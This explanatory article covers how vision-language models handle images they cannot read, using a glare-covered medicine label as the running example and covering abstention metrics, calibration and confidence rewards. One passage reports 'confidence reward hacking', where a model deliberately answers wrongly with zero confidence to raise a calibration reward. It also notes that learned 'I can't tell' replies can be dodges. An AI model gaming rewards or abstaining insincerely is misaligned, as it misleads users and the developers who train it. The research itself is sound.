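# Teaching AI models to say honestly what they cannot make out in an image

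## What a vision model receives, and why it may be unable to tell

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and replies in text. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all run on such models, and people use them to read receipts, translate menus and describe a room to someone who cannot see it. Often the model cannot make out what the person asks about because the object is behind something else, the print is too small, or the photo never uploaded. Vision-language models frequently answer anyway, and these answers look much like their others.

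Developers can train a model to reply "I can't tell from this image". That reply is a report about the model, which might produce it because it has no answer or, as a learned dodge, only because training rewarded the phrase. The two cases look identical from the outside, and much of the research on this subject is aimed at telling them apart.

Suppose someone photographs a medicine label with a phone, and glare from a lamp covers part of the print. The person then asks the model what the dose is.

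### From photograph to tokens

A language model works on sequences of vectors (lists of numbers) called tokens, each of which normally stands for a word or part of a word. To use a photograph, the system has to turn it into the same kind of vectors. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, describes the standard method. The system cuts the image into small patches, and a vision encoder, a neural network for images, converts the patches into vectors. A smaller network, the projector, then maps those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these visual tokens along with the question and writes its reply one token at a time.

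The system usually shrinks the picture before any of this happens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid, which makes 576 visual tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). A phone photo 4,000 pixels wide shrinks about twelvefold, so capital letters 30 pixels tall in the original end up two and a half pixels tall. According to a survey of the designs in *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), early models of this type discarded information before any reasoning began. Later ones cut large images into tiles or accept them at their own resolution, which takes more computation.

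Commercial services keep more detail, but they also have limits. Anthropic's *Vision* guide says that each of Claude's visual tokens covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, and that recent models shrink any image that exceeds 2,576 pixels on its long side or 4,784 tokens. The guide warns that resizing can make text less legible. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models, and the "low" detail setting on GPT-6 Astra shrinks the whole image to 512 by 512 pixels.

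Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured what this does to small print. They showed seven models random five-character codes in ten text sizes, each on a plain grey background and circled in red. For each setting, they worked out how tall a capital letter must be, in pixels of the original image, for the model to read the code half the time. The heights below come from a test image of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels, about the size of an ordinary 12-megapixel phone photo.

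| Model and setting | What a 4,000 × 3,000 photo becomes | Letter height read half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current limit | 2,212 × 1,659 | 6.5 px |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limit | 1,270 × 952 | 9.9 px |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 px on the long side (estimate) | 7.5 px |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | about 1,300 px on the long side (estimate) | 13.2 px |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | unchanged | 4 to 6 px |
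| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 | 8.5 px |

If the dose is in capitals 8 pixels tall, Sonnet will probably read it under the current limit but probably not under the older one, even though the photo and question are the same. At less than half the threshold height, none of the seven models read any code correctly. Those codes were black on a white background, which is about the easiest text to read. Text on a curved, shiny bottle would be harder.

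The person holding the phone sees none of this. A model can be right that text is too small to read in the image it received, even when the text is legible on the screen. Models don't reliably detect the loss, either. Vohra and Xu also asked about small objects in real photos, and selected the questions that a model got wrong on the full photo but right after the researchers cut it into tiles. The Claude and Gemini models said they could not tell in only about half of these cases.

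### Ambiguous, occluded, low-resolution, out of distribution

Shrinking is only one way for a picture to be difficult.

An ambiguous image is clear but supports more than one answer. If a medicine label reads "500 mg" and "take two tablets", "the dose" could mean 500 mg or 1,000 mg. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) used photographs of galaxies whose shape human annotators had disagreed about.

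In an occluded image, something covers the part that matters, such as glare over a label. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses simulated videos in which an opaque wall hides the collision that decides the outcome.

A low-resolution image covers the whole scene, but with too few pixels to make out the details. Vohra and Xu give the example of a car that is 20 pixels wide in a drone photo 8,000 pixels across. The car is about 6 pixels wide in the version Claude receives.

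An out-of-distribution image is unlike the data that the model trained on, such as a photo of a label in a script that rarely appeared in that data. This category is hard to apply to vision-language models because their training data are so vast that nobody outside the developer can say what they left out. Wang and Nalisnick therefore tested images that did not match the question. They showed models random lines and asked whether the heart trace was normal or abnormal. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model from early 2025, described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and called it normal. When the prompt allowed the answer "unknown", the same model wrote that the picture did not look like a heart trace and answered "unknown". It could apparently detect the mismatch from the start, but the first prompt gave it no way to report it.

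### Four reasons for one sentence

A model can say "I can't tell the dose from this image" for four reasons, and the person with the phone would need to respond differently to each.

The image may not contain the evidence needed to answer a question. If glare has turned the digits white, even a skilled reader could not recover them, and the remedy is another photo. A question is answerable if the supplied image contains enough evidence to settle it, so a question about the lost digits is unanswerable. Declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient is called abstention.

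Models also commonly fail to extract evidence that is present in the image they receive. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,753 failures in which an open model answered wrongly from the whole picture and correctly once it also had a close-up of the right region. To test whether the close-up helped by supplying missing pixels, the researchers held the first view fixed and changed only the second. When the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the source, enlarging the right region of that same view, which adds no information, fixed 47% to 73% of the failures. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. In one case the answer depended on a purple area that was plainly visible in the shrunken image, but the model got it only after the same pixels were spread over more image patches. New pixels were necessary for 23% to 50% of the failures at that level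 of shrinking, depending on the benchmark. These were small open models, and the researchers pointed them to the right spot, so the shares need not carry over to the strongest systems. Still, when a photo seems "too blurry" for a model, the problem evidently often lies more with the model than with the photo, and cropping the label and sending it again may work even if the crop contains nothing new.

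Sometimes the model receives no image because an app drops the attachment or the service rejects the file. In Vohra and Xu's tests, OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of 601 photos as too large. A rejection at least produces an error message. It is worse when the question reaches the model without its picture, because the model may describe an image it never received, as models did in earlier work that Vohra and Xu cite.

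Finally, a rule may forbid the model from answering. Anthropic states that Claude refuses to name people in photographs, however clear the face. OpenAI blocks the submission of CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for safety reasons. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) draws on a survey that distinguishes such refusals from abstention. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two by cause, saying that a model refuses because a request is harmful and abstains because the evidence falls short. "I can't identify this person" sounds as if the model can't see well enough to tell, so a tester who only counts such phrases will mistake refusals required by policy for admissions of uncertainty.

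### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which lies in the evidence or the event itself, and epistemic, which lies in the knowledge of whoever is judging. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction. For vision-language models, *FUSE* (2026) classes noise and ambiguity in the input as aleatoric, and weak knowledge or unfamiliar data as epistemic. If a digit on a medicine label is so smudged that any pharmacist might take it for a 3 or an 8, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the label says "b.i.d." and the model never learned that this means twice a day, the uncertainty is epistemic. The customary test is whether training on more data would help, since this reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

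Glare that hides the dose on a medicine box is hard to classify as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. No amount of training will recover digits from a white patch, so by the usual test the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the dose is not random: it is printed on the box, and a second photo from another angle would show it. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions about pictures, accordingly classifies details missing from the image as epistemic uncertainty.

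Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the trouble is general. The standard decomposition, averaged over possible data, is

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Here Y is the answer, D the training data and J a hidden fact. The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew J (aleatoric), and the last is the uncertainty that learning J would remove (epistemic). Young lets J be a fair coin flip. All the training examples come from a place where the labels have nothing to do with J, but the question concerns another place, where the label equals J. The epistemic term then stays at one bit however many training examples the model gets, while a single observation from the other place reduces it to zero.

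The medicine label resembles this case, where the printed dose corresponds to J and the second photo to the look from elsewhere. The match is loose, because training on more labels would at least teach a model which doses are common. That would improve its guesses about boxes in general, but it still would not reveal the dose printed on this box.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the two categories lose their meaning once a model can converse. The uncertainty in a vague question looks irreducible until the model asks the user what they meant. They also cite experiments in which methods for estimating the two types separately produced almost perfectly correlated numbers. Which type of uncertainty the model has matters little to the person with the label, who is better helped by being told to try again without the lamp.

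### Honest is not the same as correct

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a model as honest when its statements match its beliefs, and as accurate when its beliefs match the truth. A model with limited ability can therefore be fully honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point formally, treating an agent's answer as honest when it reports whatever the agent considers most probable.

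That definition is inadequate for the medicine label. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to 500 mg and less to every alternative. The unqualified reply "500 mg" would count as honest, and the person would take the pills. Here an honest report also has to convey how uncertain the guess is, and how much uncertainty is too much depends on how serious a mistake would be.

"I can't tell" is honest when it matches the model's own state, but a model can say it sincerely and be wrong about its limits, or be right without being sincere. On the galaxy photographs, Wang and Nalisnick's models grew less accurate as the human annotators disagreed more, but they rarely used the option to decline. Their captions, sampled 20 times for each image, were no more varied for the disputed galaxies than for the clear ones. As far as these measures could detect, the models were not concealing doubt, because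 they seem to have had none.

An insincere model can also be right by luck. If training rewards "I can't tell" for any photo with a bright patch, the model will reply correctly when glare covers the dose, but it will give the same reply when the glare falls on the barcode and the dose is in plain view. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model may accurately call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned the phrase, without inspecting anything about itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for believing a self-report. The report must match what the model does, and the two must be causally linked.

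All this assumes that a model has something like beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. In practice, researchers use a handful of measures to try to find out what a model believes.

### The basic measures

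Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. False abstention is abstaining on a question that the image does answer, and its rate is the share of answerable questions treated this way. Neither means much alone, since a model that always declines scores 100% on both. Pramono and colleagues therefore built matched pairs, two test items that are alike except that only one contains the evidence needed, like the same label with and without glare. They combine the results into one score:

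accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention rate)

Accuracy here covers only the answerable items. A model scores zero if it always abstains or never does. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable videos and 1.5% of the answerable ones, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort abstained on 10% and 0.6%, respectively.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how good a score is, rather than a decision. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if the score is the model's measured doubt, AUROC is the probability that the doubt is higher for a random glare-covered label than for a random clean one.

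A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to test what information they carry. If a probe can separate covered labels from clean ones, the activations carry that information, although the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether a model uses a given direction *v* in its activations. While the model runs, researchers replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and see whether the behaviour changes. If this makes the model decline to read a legible label, the direction can cause abstention. It might do so by creating something like doubt, or just by making the words "I can't tell" more likely.

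## When a model should answer, hedge or decline

Whether a model should say "I can't tell" depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. These measures don't determine when it should say so.

### The reject rule

Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer, takes away *k* points for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

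p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Declining earns zero, so the model should answer only when p − k(1 − p) is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives p(1 + k) > k, or

p > k / (1 + k)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of penalising errors to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

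With a penalty of k = 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 75%. If glare leaves the model 60% sure that the dose on a medicine label is 500 mg, answering would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should decline. If it is 80% sure, answering would earn 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. The threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 90% when k = 9. When k = 0, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

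The same rule can be written so that a wrong answer scores zero and declining scores *t* = k/(1 + k) of a point. If "I don't know" scores 0.75, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The rule applies the same penalty, *k*, to every mistake. This simplification matters in medicine, where misreading 500 mg as 5,000 mg is far worse than misreading it as 450 mg. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about the sign in a lift, where overstating the capacity is the dangerous error. A fuller version would give each possible mistake its own penalty, weighted by the probability of that mistake.

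### Why accuracy-only grading favours guessing

Most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to a school exam on which students do best by never leaving a blank. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher because its guesses can earn points.

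Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without images. The last two columns show the models' scores under the reject rule, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at k = 0 | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

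o4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone, although it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put the other model ahead. With a penalty of one point per error (k = 1), both models score lower than a model that declines every question.

The researchers then told the models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini answered almost every question, but its accuracy rose only to 21.8%. Assuming it mostly kept its earlier answers, it got fewer than one in ten of the extra questions right. This is fairly good evidence that it had said "I don't know" because it couldn't answer correctly, since a model that was avoiding questions it could answer would have got more of them right.

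According to Kalai and colleagues, benchmark grading shapes models because developers use the scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version to release. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

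The incentive can also act directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens those that score well. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost all successful uses of this method for reasoning score replies only on whether the answer is correct, which does not discourage guessing.

Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple method for reducing errors would affect accuracy scores, using four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. A team that ranked its models by accuracy would have rejected the method. It is plausible that some developers have done so, but the experiment doesn't show it.

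They propose printing the penalty in the question so that a model knows whether to guess. With the penalty stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. The models also declined more often as the penalty rose, as the reject rule requires, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to decline every question.

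Grading isn't the whole explanation, because models already make things up before anyone grades them. In the first stage of training a model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even when the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a judge that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. They test this judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. For a model that fits its training text well, and where there are many more ways to be wrong than right,

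rate of false statements ≳ 2 × error rate of the judge

Spelling follows patterns, so the judge does well and the model rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem.

When glare hides a dose in an image, a model can't infer the dose from general patterns, just as it can't infer a birthday it has never seen. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly will still give a plausible dose unless later training teaches it not to.

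### An answerer and a selector

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied this reasoning to questions about images. They describe a system with two parts. The answerer *f* takes an image *v* and a question *q* and always produces an answer. The selector *g* decides whether to pass that answer on:

h(v, q) = f(v, q) if g(v, q) = 1
h(v, q) = "I don't know" if g(v, q) = 0

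The selector usually works from a confidence score, passing the answer on if the score reaches a threshold and abstaining otherwise. This is selective prediction. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the error rate among those answers. If gᵢ is the selector's decision on question *i*, and eᵢ is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, then for *n* questions

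coverage = Σ gᵢ / n
risk = Σ eᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ

Here is an invented example with ten photographs of medicine labels. For the five sharp photographs, the model is 80% confident in each answer and gets four right. For the two blurred ones, it is 50% confident in each answer and gets one right. For the three with glare, it is 33% confident in each answer and gets one right.

| The model answers | Coverage | Risk | Points at k = 0 | Points at k = 1 | Points at k = 3 |
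|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp photos only | 50% | 20% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Sharp and blurred photos | 70% | 29% | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Everything | 100% | 40% | 6 | 2 | −6 |

Each step down the table increases both coverage and risk, and the best place to stop depends on the penalty *k*. With no penalty, the model should answer everything. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only for the sharp photos, where its confidence is above 75%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is exactly 50%, so answering for the two blurred photos makes no difference.

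Whitehead and colleagues use nearly the same score, called Effective Reliability, but give partial credit for answers that only some human annotators gave. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 10 and 100. If answers are marked only right or wrong, these penalties put the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, 91% and 99%. A model that abstains exactly when it would have been wrong scores the same as its ordinary accuracy, and no other way of choosing when to abstain can raise that score without changing the model's answers.

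Neither the reject rule nor this score takes into account whether the image contains the evidence. Suppose the dose is legible to a person but too small for the model, which is 40% sure of its reading. At k = 3 the model should decline, but a test built on answerable and unanswerable questions would count declining as a false abstention. Whitehead and colleagues say they want to predict when a particular model will fail, which is different from predicting whether a question is hard in itself.

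Suppose glare hides the dose completely, but 80% of boxes of this drug are 500 mg. Under the rule, the model should answer "500 mg", because a guess from general knowledge earns the same point as a reading. That answer would mislead the person who asked what the label says into thinking the model had read the number. A better reply would be that the dose is unreadable in this photo, but that most boxes of the drug contain 500 mg tablets. This reply both declines and hedges, so it doesn't fit a score whose only categories are right, wrong and declined.

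### Calibration error and the Brier score

The selector is only as good as the confidence it works from. Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy, so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the usual formula for expected calibration error, in which n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*:

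ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The model with the ten medicine labels has a calibration error of zero (treating 33% as one in three). If its stated confidence had been 90% every time and it had been right 60% of the time, the error would have been 0.3.

The Brier score works answer by answer, without bins. For a stated confidence *c*, and with *z* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the average squared error:

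Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²

Lower is better. The ten labels give 0.197.

If the model gave the same ten answers but reported 60% confidence each time, matching its overall accuracy, its calibration error would again be zero. All ten answers would fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%. But its confidence would no longer distinguish sharp photos from those covered in glare. At k = 3, where the threshold is 75%, the original model answers for the five sharp photos and scores one point, while the constant-confidence version declines every time and scores zero. At any threshold below 60%, it answers for every photo, including those covered in glare.

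| Confidence on the ten labels | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50% or 33%, depending on the photo | 0 | 0.197 | 0.73 |
| 60% for every photo | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The Brier score reflects the difference only slightly. AUROC shows it more clearly because it measures only whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

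Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could make up every answer, state 0% confidence each time, and get a perfect calibration error of zero. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would get the worst possible score. A low calibration error means that stated confidence matches accuracy on average, so it's worth also asking for a measure of ranking, which shows whether the model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

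### Rewards for honest confidence

If rewarding only accuracy encourages a model to guess, an obvious remedy is to also reward it for stating confidence that matches how often it is right. But a small change in the reward can let the model score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* adds the Brier score to the usual point for correctness. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and receives

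R = z − (c − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term penalizes the model for stating anything other than *p*. The penalty is zero when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by being honest, and its score is then *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

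Without the point for correctness, the reward is just −(c − z)², and the expected value becomes

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

For any given answer, a model still scores best by stating its true confidence, which earns −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This score is lowest at p = 50% and reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that is moderately sure of its answer can therefore score higher by giving an answer it knows is false and stating zero confidence.

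Take the label with glare, and suppose the model thinks 500 mg is 60% likely and 250 mg is 30% likely.

| Answer, with honest confidence | Correctness minus squared error | Squared error alone |
|---|---|---|
| "500 mg", 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| "250 mg", 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| "Purple", 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on squared error, the best answer scores lowest. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking, and they include abstentions if the grader marks them as wrong. "I can't tell", given with zero confidence, would then earn as much as a wrong answer such as "purple". A reward that seems likely to produce candid models could therefore teach them to dodge questions, and their perfect calibration would hide it.

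Adding some reward for correctness isn't enough either. If the developer doubles the weight on the squared error, an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p). At p = 30% that is −0.12, so a deliberate mistake again earns more. Tan and colleagues show that the combination is safe only if the squared error has no more weight than correctness. They also observe this hacking in training experiments.

Even the safe version does not teach a model to decline. "I can't tell" is marked as wrong and earns at most zero, while a guess with an honest confidence of *p* earns *p*² on average, which is more whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The model therefore learns to guess and state its confidence honestly, leaving a selector or the user to reject the answer. A developer who wants the model itself to decline when *p* is below some threshold *t* could award *t*² points for declining, because guessing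 earns less than that exactly when *p* is less than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the award would be about 0.56 points.

This reward also turns out to be the reject rule in disguise. Suppose the model's answer goes to many users, each with a threshold *t* of their own. A user accepts the answer if the stated confidence *c* is above *t*, gains 1 if it is right, and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over such thresholds always gives a reward that the model can't improve by stating false confidence or answering wrongly on purpose. If the thresholds have density 2(1 − t), the averages are

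right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²
wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

which are the two halves of the reward above. That density puts half of the imagined users below a threshold of about 29%, so they would accept an answer that was probably wrong. This makes no difference to a model that can state *p* exactly, because an exact number suits every user. A model that can't will learn to make its smallest errors where this rather tolerant public cares most, and people reading medicine labels would want a different weighting.

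### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, but a model may not behave that way.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the company's Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier revision, in August, added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. A question such as "What is the dose on this label?" has a false premise if the photo never arrived.

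In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed incorrect medication dosages, an example very close to the medicine label, among the mistakes a model might make while trying to help. It named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also lists needless caveats as a failure, alongside refusing reasonable requests over unlikely harms. So a Claude model that responded to a perfectly sharp medicine label with "I may be mistaken, please consult a pharmacist" would also fall short, though less dangerously than one that invented a dose.

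These instructions are broadly right but don't specify a threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any *k* greater than zero, so it would allow a threshold of 1% or 99%. Examples could make the threshold clearer, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new ones in the October revision have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

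### Who sets k, and whether anyone can know p

Whitehead and colleagues hold that the harm an error does depends on where people use the system. One of their main examples is an assistant for people with visual impairments, who probably can't check an answer themselves. A wrong answer harms them more than it harms someone who can look at the label again. The company that trains the model doesn't know which kind of user is asking, but a company that builds an app for blind users does, and it could set a high confidence threshold for all of them. Even in that app, the threshold should be lower for a question about the colour of a shirt than for one about a dose. Users know the stakes best, but they rarely put a confidence threshold in their prompts.

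Hedging is a partial solution. If the model says "probably 500 mg, about 60% likely, but glare covers part of the number", it gives the person *p* and lets them apply their own *k*. They can decide that 60% is enough for sorting a cupboard but not for taking a tablet. This works only if people act on the number. Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold a low-confidence answer from users who would disregard the warning. "Probably" on its own is harder to use than a percentage, since it might mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another.

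Reporting *p* also assumes that the model has it, and nobody can observe *p* directly. Wang and colleagues estimate it by having a model answer the same question many times, 50 by default, and counting how often it is right. That works in training, where the researchers have an answer key. The person holding the medicine has no answer key and can at most check whether repeated answers agree. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer would pass that check.

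Even with an answer key, calibration doesn't determine a single correct value of *p*. In the example with ten labels, the original model gave a photo with glare 33% and the constant forecaster gave it 60%, and both were perfectly calibrated. The lower number is more useful because it takes the visible glare into account. A more careful model might distinguish glare over the first digit from glare over the unit and give a different calibrated probability for each. If a model used all the evidence, *p* would be 1 or 0, because the answer about this one box is either right or wrong. Any value in between reflects how much of the available evidence the model has used.

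## How well confidence tracks error on blurred, corrupted and unfamiliar images

Nobody can observe *p* for a single answer, but researchers can mark thousands of answers and check whether a model was less confident where it was wrong. The result depends heavily on which confidence score they use.

### Four ways to get a confidence score

The first score is token confidence. At each step of a reply, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A common score is the average probability of the *T* tokens it actually wrote:

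token confidence = (1 / T) × Σ p(tokenᵢ | image, question, earlier tokens)

If a model reading a medicine label writes "500" with a probability of 0.70 and then "mg" with a probability of 0.98, its token confidence is 0.84. The easy second token hides some of the doubt about the number. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, take the log-probability z of each option's letter and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

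p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Some studies use token entropy instead, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives at each step.

Stated confidence is simpler to get. The prompt asks the model to add a number to its answer, such as "500 mg, 90%", and a program extracts it. This is the only score of the four an ordinary user can easily see. But the model writes the number the same way it writes everything else, so "90%" can be a stock phrase rather than an estimate.

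A third approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "500 mg" and "half a gram" count as one answer. If w_k is the share of answers in group *k*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ w_k ln w_k

Ten answers that all mean 500 mg give an entropy of zero. If six mean 500 mg, three mean 250 mg and one means 100 mg, the entropy is about 0.90.

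Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a number. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer picks an acceptable error rate α and collects *n* calibration questions with known answers. Each question gets a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The developer sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

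Suppose the developer accepts a 20% error rate and has nine photographs of medicine labels. The model gave the right dose probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 60%, 45%, 25% and 10%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The set for a new photo therefore contains every dose with a probability of at least 25%. In each of these invented cases, the label actually says 500 mg:

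| New photo | 100 mg | 250 mg | 500 mg | 1,000 mg | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 2% | 4% | 92% | 2% | 500 mg |
| Glare on part of the number | 6% | 35% | 55% | 4% | 250 or 500 mg |
| Number completely hidden | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | All four |
| Dark, and misread | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 250 mg |

The sets are guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, on average, for photos drawn from the same source as the calibration photos. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular photo, and it no longer holds if the developer calibrated on sharp photos and the user sends dark ones. The set in the last row is as narrow as the set for the sharp photo, but it doesn't contain the right answer.

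### Learned selectors, 2022 and 2023

Whitehead and colleagues introduced abstention to visual question answering in 2022, letting models decline to answer when the standard models answered every question. They required that at most 1% of the answers given be wrong. Their best models were right on more than 70% of the questions in VQA v2, a large set of everyday questions about photos. But when they used the probability of a model's top answer as its confidence, one of these models could answer only 6.8% of the questions within the 1% limit.

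Training a separate selector raised coverage at 1% risk to 15.6%. The selector is a small network that takes the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer, and predicts how accurate the answer will be.

A selector learns from examples of the model's mistakes, but the model makes few mistakes on its own training data because it has already fitted the answers. A selector trained on the same data may learn to let nearly every answer through. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, addressed this by splitting the training data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on all the others and had it answer the questions it had not seen. They then trained the final model's selector on these answers, which contained more realistic mistakes.

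Coverage at 1% risk rose from 15.79% with the earlier method to 32.92% with the new one, mostly because a better model answered the questions. With CLIP-ViL, the model behind the 15.79%, the new method reached 18.40%. With the stronger OFA-Large, a selector trained in the ordinary way reached 31.47%, so the new method added about 1.5 percentage points. Even then, a model that was right on 78% of the questions could answer only a third of them at 1% risk.

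Results were worse with unfamiliar questions. When one question in ten came from AdVQA, a set that people wrote to fool such models, the top-answer probability gave less than 5% coverage at 1% risk, while the best selector gave 25.38%. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best cutoff after seeing the results. A developer has to pick one in advance, and Dancette and colleagues note that a cutoff chosen on familiar data does not carry over to unfamiliar data.

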